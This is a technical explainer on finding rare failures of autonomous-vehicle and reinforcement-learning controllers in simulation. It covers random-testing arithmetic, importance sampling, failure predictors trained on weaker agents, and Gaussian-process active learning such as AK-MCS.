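# Finding rare failures of autonomous-vehicle controllers in simulation with few runs

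## Why rare driving failures take so many simulated runs to find

Developers of autonomous vehicles need to know which traffic situations will make the control software crash the car, and how often, before the car meets those situations on a public road. They cannot learn this from road testing alone. Chakra (2022), in *Exiting the Simulation*, a survey of driving simulators, cites an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive "hundreds of millions of miles", and on some assumptions hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their safety. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where a crash hurts nobody and an engineer can replay the same ten seconds of traffic with one detail changed. But simulation does not make failures more frequent, so a good controller can complete tens of thousands of random simulated drives without a collision and still have a serious fault.

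*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that mathematically proving a large system safe is often infeasible, because a proof has to cover every possible course of events, although it would require no simulated drives. The survey covers methods that treat the software as a black box. The tester chooses the inputs and observes the outputs, without needing to know how the software works inside. Because testing each input takes simulator time, the tester has to decide which ones to try.

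### The parts of a simulated test

The *system under test* is the driving controller, or the full driving software, whose failures the tester is looking for. A simulator supplies the road, the other road users and the physics. The research literature on automated driving defines a scenario as a sequence of scenes that develops over time, and *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) adopts that definition in its review of 86 papers. Search methods need a narrower definition, in which a *scenario* is one setting of everything the tester controls: starting positions, speeds, the shape of the road, sensor errors and the behaviour of other road users. A *run*, which many papers call an episode or a rollout, is one simulation of one scenario from start to end. The computing effort of a search is usually measured in runs.

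A simulation might test how a car responds when the car ahead suddenly brakes. Four numbers might define each scenario: the gap between the cars, their two speeds and how hard the front car brakes. Some combinations are common on real roads, while others hardly ever occur. The *base distribution* is the probability distribution that describes how often the tester assumes each scenario occurs in ordinary driving. The *failure rate*, p, is the probability that a scenario drawn from the base distribution ends in failure.

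A run counts as a failure when its *safety metric*, a number for how close the run came to an accident, reaches a set threshold. For collisions, the usual metric is the smallest distance between the car and any other road user during the run, with failure at zero. A tester who also wants to count near misses can set the threshold at half a metre. The metric also helps the search, because it distinguishes a run that missed by twenty metres from one that missed by twenty centimetres, and a search method can follow falling values towards a collision. If the only result is "crash" or "no crash", the method has no such guidance until the first crash. Distance is a crude measure of danger, though, because a car that overtakes correctly in the next lane also comes within a metre or two of the other vehicle. Some testers therefore add the time left before a collision at current speeds, or the braking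 needed to avoid one.

### A few fixed numbers, or a disturbance at every step

Scenarios differ greatly in how many numbers are needed to describe them. In the driving experiment of Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a scenario is the shape of a race track, described by twelve numbers that the tester fixes before the run starts. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, simulate a car crossing a four-way intersection while another car approaches. They vary the starting positions and speeds and add an error to what the car perceives at each of 23 time steps. Each error has four components (two of position, two of velocity), so the errors alone require 92 numbers.

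If each number could take only three values, 12 numbers would give about 530,000 possible tracks, while 92 would give about 10^44 possible error sequences. The Stanford AI Lab, in an introduction to black-box safety validation, describes searching for a failing sequence as much more challenging than searching for a single failing disturbance. One advantage of a sequence is that, if the simulator allows it, a search method can choose the next disturbance based on how the run is going, which is impossible when the tester settles everything at the start.

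In either case, some randomness may remain outside the tester's control. Uesato and colleagues explicitly allow the same starting condition to end in a crash on one run and not on the next, so a scenario has a probability of failure rather than a fixed outcome.

### The arithmetic of random testing

The standard baseline is *plain Monte Carlo*: draw scenarios at random from the base distribution and run each one. A single run passes with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

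1 − (1 − p)^n.

That chance is 95% when (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p for small p, this takes about 3/p runs.

Suppose a controller fails in 1 of every 100,000 scenarios and a run takes 30 seconds.

| Random runs | Simulator time | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 83 hours | 9.5% |
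| 100,000 | 833 hours | 63.2% |
| 200,000 | 1,667 hours | 86.5% |
| 300,000 | 2,500 hours | 95.0% |
| 460,000 | 3,833 hours | 99.0% |

Running 300,000 simulations takes 104 days on one machine. A hundred machines in parallel would finish in about 25 hours, but the total computing bill would be the same, and the team would pay it again for each new version of the software. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 runs is high enough to matter. If each run represents 30 seconds of ordinary driving, that rate means one failure per 833 hours of driving, and a fleet of a thousand cars, each driving an hour a day, would average more than one failure a day.

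An event with a 1 in 100,000 chance per run will fail to appear in 100,000 runs more than a third of the time, as the row for 100,000 runs shows. Uesato and colleagues show more generally that if a failure has probability p per run, the chance of seeing none in c/p runs approaches e^−c as p becomes small. (They state in their appendix that this chance is more than 50% for 2/p runs, but their formula gives 13.5%.) On their driving task, random testing needed about 1,000 runs, or 2.7 hours, to find a failure of the median controller, which is tolerable. But one agent they trained to make a simulated humanoid stand fell only once in 110,000 runs. Even 300,000 random runs, more than the agent's entire training had used, would have left a 6.5% chance of seeing no fall.

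Wang and colleagues ran enough random simulations to have a reference for comparison. When the other car came from the same road as the car under test, they needed 707,200,000 runs to collect 1,028 collisions, a rate of about 1 in 690,000. When it came from the opposite road, 2,500,000 runs produced 1,892 collisions, a rate about 500 times higher with the same controller. Covering all four directions of approach took a dedicated computer cluster three weeks, even though the simulator was simple and had only two cars. They wanted a thousand failures because learning how and how often a system fails takes far more runs than finding one failure.

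### What a clean record shows

The same formula also gives an upper bound on the failure rate p after n runs without a failure. If p were 3/n or higher, all n runs would pass at most about 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper 95% confidence bound on p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, trace it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate for large n.

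A loose statistical bound can require far more runs than necessary to reach the same conclusion. Corso and colleagues also give a bound for the case of zero failures, based on Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages. Reaching 95% confidence that p lies below 1 in 100,000 takes some 18 billion clean runs with that bound, but 300,000 with the rule of three. Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs because it holds for any quantity confined to a fixed range and does not use the fact that rare events vary little from sample to sample.

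The true rate could be anywhere from zero to just under the 3/n bound. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck in 2,000 random runs in which another vehicle cuts in ahead. The runs took just over 26 hours and produced no collision. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below 0.15%, or 1 in 667, under the sensor errors they assumed. Two guided search methods then found simulated collisions in the same manoeuvre, which is consistent with the random runs because a rate below 0.15% can still be above zero.

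The runs must also be independent draws. Replaying 1,000 scenarios 300 times each does not give 300,000 independent runs, even if the replays vary slightly at random. The 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, so a tester who wants to claim a 95% probability that p is below the limit has to start from a prior belief about p and update it with the results. Corso and colleagues describe how to do this with a Beta distribution. If the prior treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the limit is again about 3/n.

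### Four different things a tester may want

"Finding failures" can mean at least four things. Corso and colleagues distinguish three: finding any failure (often called falsification), finding the most likely failure, and estimating the failure rate. A fourth goal is to find many different failures, so that engineers can see the separate faults behind them. Methods built for the other goals often neglect this one. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to settle on one failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Finding many failures does not guarantee that they differ in ways that matter. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of scenarios of which only 4 were distinct, while another 48 differed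 from them only in objects that did not affect how the car drove.

An invented example shows how the goals conflict. A team has repaired a controller after a crash with a pedestrian who ran out from behind a van, and the team has one run left before a deadline. Four groups of scenarios remain untested on the new version. The scenarios within each group are so alike that they all fail or all pass, so one run shows the result for the whole group. The team has used earlier data to estimate the chance that each group fails.

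| Group of scenarios | Occurrences per 100 million runs | Estimated chance that the group fails | Expected failures per 100 million runs | Uncertainty (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian runs out from behind a van | 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Car cuts in at close range | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 490 |
| Cyclist comes the wrong way round a bend | 10 | 70% | 7 | 4.6 |
| Car ahead brakes hard for debris | 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 995 |

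To show that the new version can still fail, the team should run the pedestrian scenario, which has a 90% chance of failure. It almost never occurs, but that doesn't matter for this aim. To find a failure that is likely on the road, the team should run the close cut-in, where frequency times chance of failure is highest. To find a kind of failure not yet recorded, it should try the cyclist. To estimate the failure rate, it should run the hard braking, although the run will almost certainly pass. That group is so common that even a 1% doubt about it adds more uncertainty to the overall rate than everything else in the table, and one run removes the doubt.

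Uesato and colleagues prove that finding a failure and estimating the failure rate require different sampling. If the tester knew every scenario's probability of failure, the quickest way to find a crash would be to run the most failure-prone scenario repeatedly, but this would give a poor estimate of the failure rate. The best sampling for an estimate covers every scenario that can fail, choosing each in proportion to how often it occurs times the square root of its probability of failure.

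Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* that a good method for estimating the failure rate also finds a first failure and the most likely one, because it has to map the failing scenarios anyway. They are right, but the mapping takes extra runs that a team doesn't need if it only has to show that a release is unfit, since it can stop at the first collision.

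### Surrogate models, exploration and importance weights

Many of the search methods get the estimated chances in the table from a *surrogate model*, a learned model that quickly predicts the result of a run without running the simulator. The tester runs some scenarios, fits the model to the results, and uses it to predict the results of thousands of scenarios in the time that one simulator run would take. The tester then simulates only the promising ones. The surrogate can be wrong, especially about scenarios far from any that have already been run, so a predicted failure counts only once the simulator confirms it.

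A tester has to balance *exploiting* the model's predictions against *exploring* scenarios where those predictions are uncertain. Suppose the model gives one scenario a 50% chance of failure, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and another a 30% chance, with a standard deviation of 25. A tester who only exploits runs the first, and will probably keep running similar scenarios. One common rule, which Moss and colleagues explain, scores each scenario by its predicted chance of failure plus λ times the standard deviation. The first scenario scores higher when λ is 0, but when λ is 2 the scores are 60 and 80, so the tester runs the second. If λ is too small, whole regions go untested, and if it is too large, the tester uses up the runs on scenarios chosen only because their predictions are uncertain. Moss and colleagues' own method, which they applied to a runway detector for aircraft,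 alternates between testing where the model is most uncertain, testing at the predicted border between failing and passing, and sampling inside the predicted failing region.

If a tester samples dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in the base distribution, the fraction of runs that crash no longer estimates the failure rate. Weighting each run by its *importance weight*, p(x)/q(x), corrects this, where p(x) is the density of scenario x in the base distribution and q(x) is the density with which the tester samples it. Suppose slippery bends make up 1 in 1,000 scenarios in the base distribution and the tester makes them 1 in 10. Each run on a slippery bend then has a weight of 0.001/0.1, or 1/100. If 20 of 1,000 runs crash, all on slippery bends, they count as 0.2 of a crash, and the estimated failure rate is 0.2/1,000, or 1 in 5,000, rather than 2%. The correction works only if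 the tester gives every scenario that can fail some chance of being sampled.

### The simulator and the base distribution have to be right

All of this arithmetic assumes that the simulated car, road and traffic behave as real ones would. Zhang and colleagues say their whole field presupposes a faithful simulator, which they call "a challenge on its own". A search can miss real collisions if tyres grip too well in the simulator, and it can find collisions that would not happen in reality if simulated pedestrians never hesitate.

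The base distribution is a second assumption, and often a weaker one. Wang and colleagues set the size of their sensor errors "to ensure a reasonable failure rate". That is sensible for an experiment, but it means the rate of 1 in 690,000 does not describe any real car. Warner and colleagues also chose a noise level instead of measuring the truck's sensors. They meant it as an upper limit for a sensor within its specification, and reason that a better sensor should do no worse. Public benchmarks have a related weakness. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* criticises the CARLA Leaderboard, a ranking of driving software in simulation, for adding up failures across kinds of test case without explaining how the number of each kind relates to its frequency on real roads.

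An error in the base distribution harms some goals more than others. A collision found in simulation is still a collision in that simulator, however often the scenario occurs, and an engineer can study it. Correcting the frequencies may change which failure is most likely. The error affects the estimated failure rate most directly. If every failure needs rain, and rain is three times as common as the tester assumed, the true rate is three times the estimate. Further runs from the same distribution will make the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

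## A failure predictor learned from weaker agents: a racing car and a braking car

A surrogate model that predicts failures has to learn from examples of failure, but a good controller rarely fails. If it crashes once in 100,000 runs, a tester needs about ten million runs to collect 100 crashes. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind avoided running that many simulations by using crashes from the controllers' own training. Their controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, and they crash often before they drive well. The training software can record these early crashes without any extra simulation.

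### Training the predictor and searching with it

In the driving experiment, the controller drives alone around a track in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator. It earns reward for forward progress, and any collision with a wall counts as a failure. Each scenario is a track shape. Each controller trained for about 270,000 runs on tracks with sharper bends than those in the base distribution, which cut the failure rate roughly twentyfold.

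For each training run, the team recorded the track, the stage of training, and whether the car crashed. They trained a small neural network to predict the probability of a crash from the track and the training stage. They used only the last 150,000 runs, which left out the beginning of training, when the car crashes very often. Fitting the network took 4.5 minutes on one graphics processor. The paper abbreviates the predictor to AVF. Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) spell this out as "adversarial value function" in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*.

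The search is a short loop:

1. Draw n tracks at random from the base distribution.
2. Predict the probability of a crash on each.
3. Run the controller on the track with the highest prediction.
4. If it passes, discard all n tracks and draw n new ones.

The team used n = 1,000 for driving, so each simulated run followed 1,000 predictions, which cost almost nothing.

If the tester knew every track's crash probability, the loop would be unnecessary, because repeating the worst track would find a crash in the fewest runs on average. Uesato and colleagues leave out the proof, which is short. Let M be the crash probability on the worst track. Each run crashes with probability at most M, whichever track the tester picks, and the tester learns nothing from earlier runs without a crash because it already knows the probabilities. The expected number of runs is therefore at least 1/M, and repeating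 the worst track takes exactly 1/M on average. If the worst track causes a crash 40% of the time, the search takes 2.5 runs on average.

This strategy is risky with a learned predictor, which may mistakenly rate a track that the car always handles as the most likely to cause a failure. A tester who kept repeating that track would never see a crash. Drawing new tracks each time limits the effect of any single mistake.

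### Why the crashes of a worse driver help

Uesato and colleagues explain the benefit with a simplified case. Suppose the probability of failure is a product,

f(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ),

where x is the track and θ is the version of the controller. The factor g depends only on how hard the track is, and h only on how weak the controller is. If an early version crashes in 2% of runs and the finished one in 0.02%, the early version produces crashes 100 times faster, and each crash teaches the predictor just as much about g. Mistakes about h do no harm to the search. A predictor that overstates every crash probability tenfold still ranks the tracks in the right order, and the loop uses only the ranking.

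Real controllers may not improve so evenly. An early version might crash in hairpins and on long fast bends, and further training might fix only the hairpin crashes. A predictor trained mostly on hairpin crashes would then direct the tester to tracks that are now safe. Because the training stage is one of its inputs, the predictor can in principle learn that hairpins stop being dangerous late in training, but only if the record contains enough late runs on both kinds of bend. The paper acknowledges that its approach is insufficient if the finished controller fails in ways that look nothing like the earlier failures.

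### Five runs instead of a thousand

The team tested five separately trained driving controllers. The guided search needed a median of 5 runs (range 3 to 11) to find a crash, while random testing needed a median of 1,000 (range 200 to 2,700). Random testing needed 65 to 250 times as many runs, depending on the controller, with a median of 198. The median computing time for a search fell from 2.7 hours to 1.1 minutes, or to about 6 minutes including training the predictor.

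Crashing once in a thousand runs is not rare by the standards of road safety. The simulated humanoid provides stronger evidence because its failures were rarer, with a median rate of 1 in 110,000. The guided search, with n = 10,000, needed a median of 33 runs to find a failure, and the median speed-up was 3,100 times.

The larger factor does not mean that the humanoid's predictor was more accurate. If the failure rate is p, running all n random scenarios in a batch would produce np failures on average, so the one scenario the tester does run fails with probability at most np. The speed-up over random testing is therefore at most n. It is also at most 1/p, because every search takes at least one run, so for a controller that fails once in 1,000 runs it cannot exceed 1,000. Uesato and colleagues also tried batches ten times smaller and ten times larger, and the table shows their medians beside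 the limit on the speed-up.

| Task and median failure rate | Batch size n | Median runs to a failure | Lowest possible average at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 23 | 10 |
| | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| | 10,000 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanoid, 1 in 110,000 | 1,000 | 173 | 110 |
| | 10,000 | 33 | 11 |
| | 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |

With small batches, the search comes within about a factor of two of the limit, because most batches contain no failing scenario and so no predictor could do much better. The humanoid search with large batches is ten times worse than the limit because the predictor makes errors. Larger batches still reduce the number of runs needed on both tasks.

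The team also tried simply rerunning the scenarios that had caused failures during training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, far fewer than random testing. But one of the five humanoid agents had learned to handle all its recorded failures, although it could still fall from other starting poses. In the driving task, training had used sharper bends, so fewer than 20 of the recorded crash tracks could occur under the base distribution, and the finished controller crashed on none of them. The predictor had to generalise from tracks the finished controller could drive to tracks it could not, and it generalised successfully on these two tasks.

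### Estimating the failure rate with the square root

The same predictor can reduce the runs needed to estimate how often the controller fails. The tester draws tracks from the base distribution and keeps each with probability √f, where f is the predicted probability of a crash. The tester then runs the controller only on the tracks kept, counts each crash as 1/√f, and averages over the runs. The estimated failure rate is that average times the mean of √f over a large random sample of tracks from the base distribution, which takes predictions but no simulation. This is importance weighting, so a poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, as long as f is never zero on a track where the car can crash.

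The square root comes from the randomness that remains when the track is fixed. A run on track x contributes its weight p(x)/q(x) if the car crashes and zero if it doesn't. Minimising the variance of the estimate means minimising the average squared contribution, which is the sum over all tracks of

p(x)² f(x) / q(x).

Sampling a track more often shrinks its term but leaves fewer runs for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). If every track either always or never caused a crash, f would be 1 or 0, so √f would equal f and the rule would be to sample only the failing tracks, in proportion to how often they occur.

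An example with two classes of track shows the effect. Suppose that 1% of tracks are twisty and cause a crash in 9% of runs, while the other 99% are gentle and cause a crash in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The overall failure rate is then 0.0009 + 0.000099, or almost exactly 1 in 1,000. With a perfect predictor, the three sampling rules need the numbers of runs below to bring the standard error down to 20% of the true rate.

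| How the tester samples tracks | Share of runs on twisty tracks | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1% | 25,000 |
| Base frequency × √f | 23% | 4,100 |
| Base frequency × f | 90% | 25,000 |

Sampling in proportion to f itself gains nothing over plain Monte Carlo. The two have exactly the same variance whenever every scenario has some chance of failing. Sampling in proportion to f leaves only a tenth of the runs for gentle tracks, where crashes are very unlikely but each counts as ten, so the estimate is noisy. Under the square-root rule, a crash on a gentle track counts as only 1.3.

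Uesato and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. Their method needed 750 runs for driving, instead of 11,000 with plain Monte Carlo, and 15,000 for the humanoid, instead of 510,000. These gains, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are much smaller than those for search, because an estimate has to account for all the failing scenarios. A factor of three is also a loose target. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, any estimate between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 333 counts as correct.

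The team could check these answers because they had measured the true rates separately, with 5 million driving runs and 20 million humanoid runs. A tester who needs the method won't have those rates. If the predictor gives a low f to a kind of track that causes crashes, a small sample will probably contain none of those crashes, and the estimate will be too low without the tester being able to tell from the data. The team acknowledges this risk but expects a predictor trained on weaker agents to err towards overestimating danger. They also suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside the method, which at worst doubles the number of runs.

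### A car that has to brake in time

*Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) independently tested the method on a braking controller. The car detects an obstacle 100 metres ahead and earns the highest reward for stopping five to ten metres short of it. In the simpler version, the road is uniform and only the starting speed varies. The harder version adds a patch of road whose friction, size and position also vary.

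They compared the predictor with a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They fitted it to the starting conditions of past failures, using three clusters for the patched road. A tester samples a starting condition from the mixture and runs it, without ranking a batch of candidates first. An engineer can also add failures from other sources, such as road statistics or expert knowledge, and refit the mixture as new failures are found.

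In ten consecutive searches on the patched road, random testing needed an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, the predictor 24 and the mixture 6. (The paper's text gives 6 for the predictor, but the ten results in its table average 24.) Ten searches is a small sample when luck matters so much, as random testing took anywhere from 518 to 131,188 runs. The researchers also collected 100 failures with each method on both roads.

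| Average runs per failure, over 100 failures | Uniform road | Patched road |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10,738 | 22,252 |
| Predictor | 6 | 36 |
| Gaussian mixture | 3,991 | 4 |
| Predictor and mixture in alternation | 3 | 5 |

The mixture did badly on the easier road. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to the failures during training being far from those of the finished controller. The predictor learned from the same record but needed only 6 runs, probably because a network can extend a trend such as "faster is worse" beyond the fastest recorded crash, while a mixture seldom produces samples far from its data. Alternating the two methods and adding each failure the predictor found to the mixture's data worked well on both roads.

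However, they also found that the predictor's quality varied greatly with how the controller's training had gone, although they give no figures. A controller trained by reinforcement learning does not improve steadily. It can forget a manoeuvre it had mastered, and the random noise that developers add to its actions during training causes some failures unrelated to the starting condition. Limiting the size of each training update made little difference. Uesato and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they ran 50 saved versions of a humanoid agent 160,000 times each. Later versions were not reliably safer, and the last was not the safest.

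### New failures, or the same one again

Neither team measured how much the failures they found differed. On the uniform braking road, failures can differ only in speed. If the controller crashes only above some threshold speed, a failure rate of 1 in 10,738 implies a threshold near 79 miles per hour. All 100 failures would then be instances of a single fault, which a tester could have found by trying the highest speeds first. Feeding each new failure back into the mixture also makes later samples more similar to the failures already found.

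*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) applied the search loop of Uesato and colleagues to three other agents and measured the variety of the failures by grouping them into clusters of similar scenarios. On a parking task, 100 guided runs produced 13 failures on average, against 1 for random testing, but within each repetition of the experiment all the failures fell into a single cluster. On a task of driving around generated tracks, the guided search found 5 failures against 1, and they were more varied. For a walking humanoid, both methods found about 1. These agents failed in roughly 1% of random runs, so the experiment is weak evidence about very rare failures, but the parking result shows that a search guided by a predictor can keep finding similar failures.

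Searches that start from recorded failures are more likely to produce repeats. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a genetic algorithm, which breeds new scenarios from old ones, starting with crashes in a driving agent's training log. It found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, of which 33.0 were exact copies of logged scenarios. Ranking freshly drawn tracks, as Uesato and colleagues do, gave 12.2 failures that were not in the log, covering about five clusters of driving behaviour instead of one. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) addresses this problem by making the search reward differences between scenarios as well as predicted failure.

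### Does the finished controller fail like its predecessors?

The method depends on weaker agents' failures helping to predict the finished agent's, and replaying old failures gives mixed evidence for this. In Biagiola and Tonella's parking task, the finished agent still failed in 31 of every 100 replayed training failures, more than with the guided search. When they trained agents in easier environments, replay did no better than random testing on two of three tasks.

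For a more direct check, Xu and colleagues took scenarios, both passes and failures, from the training logs of three agents and reran each with the finished agent. The approximate shares below follow from their counts.

| Agent | Logged failures that still fail | Failure rate of the finished agent in all rerun scenarios | Finished agent's failures that the log records as passes |
|---|---|---|---|
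| Parking | 40% | 1.4% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 6.6% | 57% |
| Driving | 62% | 12.8% | 44% |

If an earlier version failed a scenario, the finished agent is about 5 times more likely than average to fail it too in the driving task, and nearly 30 times more likely in the parking task. The central assumption therefore holds well enough to be useful. But between 30% and 57% of the finished agent's failures occurred in scenarios that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each scenario only once and the outcome can vary between runs, so the real shift in failures is probably smaller than the table shows.

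The predictor's limited accuracy turned out to be a bigger problem than the old labels. Xu and colleagues trained a predictor like Biagiola and Tonella's on the logs and scored how well it ranked failures above passes. On their scale, a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random ranking scores the failure rate. For the parking agent, the predictor scored 0.074 against the logged results and 0.061 against the finished agent's results. For the driving agent, it scored 0.213 and 0.235. Relative to a random ranking, it predicted the finished agent's failures about as well as the logged ones, but it didn't predict either very well.

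Their own predictor also learns from the step-by-step records in the log to predict how a run would unfold. It raised the scores against the new results to 0.120 for parking and 0.422 for driving. However, all three of their agents fail far more often than the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues. A controller that fails once in 100,000 runs may have lost most of the faults it shared with its weaker versions.

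## Active learning with a Gaussian process: mapping the border between safe and failing scenarios

A tester who has no training log, or who doubts that the controller's crashes during training resemble those it has now, can build a surrogate model from runs of the finished controller alone. Few of those runs, perhaps none, will be crashes, so the tester has to fit the surrogate to how close each run came to crashing. Testers often use a Gaussian process for this because it can make useful predictions from a few dozen runs. It also gives each prediction a standard deviation, which helps the tester decide which scenarios are worth running next.

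### Predicting an untried scenario

A Gaussian process assumes that similar scenarios have similar safety metrics. Let the metric be a margin: the smallest distance to another road user minus a required distance, so that a run fails if its margin is below zero. Before any runs, the model gives every scenario the same expected margin m and standard deviation s. A formula called the kernel sets the correlation r between the margins of two scenarios. A common choice is r = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the difference between the scenarios and the length scale ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades. After one run with margin y, the prediction for another scenario is

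m + r(y − m), with standard deviation s√(1 − r²).

Suppose a car follows another that brakes suddenly, and only the starting gap varies. Let m be 5 metres, s 4 metres and ℓ 10 metres. The tester has made one run, with a gap of 20 metres, and it ended with a margin of 1 metre.

| Starting gap | Predicted margin | Standard deviation | Chance that the margin is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 2.6 m | 3.2 m | 21% |
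| 20 m (already run) | 1.0 m | 0 | 0% |
| 25 m | 1.5 m | 1.9 m | 22% |
| 40 m | 4.5 m | 4.0 m | 13% |

The model predicts a larger margin for a 10-metre gap than for a 20-metre one, which is implausible, but nothing in the formula makes short gaps more dangerous. Far from the data, the prediction returns towards the average, and the tester can tell that it is unreliable only from the larger standard deviation.

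*AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) gives the general formulas for combining any number of runs. The predicted margin is m + kᵀK⁻¹(g − m) and its variance is s² − kᵀK⁻¹k, where g lists the observed margins, k holds the covariance of the new scenario with each earlier run, and K holds the covariances among those runs. Inverting K prevents ten nearly identical runs from counting as ten separate pieces of evidence. The software usually sets m, s and ℓ to the values that make the observed results most probable.

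### AK-MCS, step by step

Echard, Gayton and Lemaire (2011), in *AK-MCS*, combined this model with Monte Carlo sampling to estimate how often engineered structures fail. The initials stand for active learning, Kriging (an engineering name for Gaussian-process prediction) and Monte Carlo simulation. An earlier method, EGRA, estimated the failure rate only after it had finished choosing runs. AK-MCS does both together, and *Active learning for structural reliability* (2021) credits it with greatly reducing the computation by choosing only from a fixed set of candidates. For a driving controller, the steps are:

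1. Draw a large set of candidate scenarios from the base distribution, without running them.
2. Run a few of them, perhaps a dozen.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
4. For every candidate, calculate U, the distance of the predicted margin from the failure threshold divided by its standard deviation.
5. If any U is below 2, run the candidate with the smallest U, add the result and return to step 3.
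6. Once every U is at least 2, label each candidate safe or failing by its predicted margin. The share labelled failing is the estimated failure rate.

Each unknown margin is normally distributed under the model, so a candidate's label has probability Φ(−U) of being wrong, where Φ(−U) is the chance that a normal variable falls more than U standard deviations below its mean.

Suppose one candidate has a predicted margin of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, so U = 2 and the chance of a wrong label is about 2%. A second has a predicted margin of 3 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres, so U = 0.5 and the chance is about 31%. AK-MCS runs the second, even though its predicted margin is larger, because its prediction is so uncertain that the "safe" label is not much better than a guess. The first is predicted to be closer to failure, but its label is probably already right.

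The estimate has a sampling error even if every candidate is labeled correctly, because the candidates are a random sample. The estimate's standard deviation, as a fraction of the failure rate p, is √((1 − p)/(pN)) for N candidates. *CSP-free adaptive Kriging surrogate model method for reliability analysis* (2023) explains that the tester has to draw more candidates if this fraction exceeds a preset limit. For a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 and a limit of 10%, the tester needs ten million candidates. That is a large number of margins to predict, though predicting them takes far less computation than simulating ten million runs.

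When failures are rare, the stopping rule can also allow more wrong labels than there are real failures. Suppose 100 of the ten million candidates fail, and 10,000 safe ones have a U of exactly 2. Those 10,000 labels all meet the standard, yet about 230 of them are expected to be wrong, more than twice the number of real failures. Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, uses a stricter rule that adds up the chance of a wrong label over all the candidates and stops when the total is at most 2% of the number predicted to fail, twice in a row.

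### Worst case, border or failure rate

AK-MCS chooses runs to locate the border between safe and failing scenarios. A tester can also use the same Gaussian process to search for the worst scenario, or to reduce the error in the estimated failure rate directly. In this invented example, each row stands for a group of nearly identical scenarios.

| Group | Predicted margin ± standard deviation | Prediction minus two standard deviations | Chance of a wrong label | Occurrences per 10,000 runs | Expected wrong labels per 10,000 runs |
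|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 ± 1.5 m | −9 m | 0.003% | 1 | 0.00003 |
| B | 0.5 ± 1 m | −1.5 m | 31% | 10 | 3 |
| C | 3 ± 2.5 m | −2 m | 12% | 1,000 | 115 |

*Bayesian optimisation* looks for the lowest or highest value of an unknown function in few evaluations. One version would run scenario A, which has the lowest value in the third column. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) applies the approach to a motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path, connected to a detailed simulator. After some random runs, the method repeatedly fits a Gaussian process to a metric and uses the model to help choose the next scenario. The metric can be, for example, time to collision or post-encroachment time, which is the interval between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

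This is efficient if the tester needs only one crash, but most further runs then simulate worse versions of that crash. The tester also cannot be sure of having found the worst case, a limitation that *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) notes for optimisation methods generally.

Learning the border means running B. *Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (2021) observes that this requires a surrogate that is accurate over more of the scenario space than a search for one failure does. The result is more useful to an engineer because it shows how short a gap the controller tolerates at each speed. But much of the border may run through scenarios that hardly ever occur, and finding its exact position there wastes runs. U is close to zero everywhere along the predicted border,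 however improbable the scenario, so a computer that can choose any scenario may choose improbable ones. The candidate set in AK-MCS limits this waste because it contains few improbable scenarios.

*Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2019) maps the border without active learning. The researchers fitted a Gaussian process to simulated runs labelled successful or unsuccessful, then used it to predict scenarios on the border, which they propose as test cases. The method found the border adequately, and the model was more confident where there were more runs near the border. But the researchers left choosing runs near the border to future work, so many of their runs could fall where the result was already clear.

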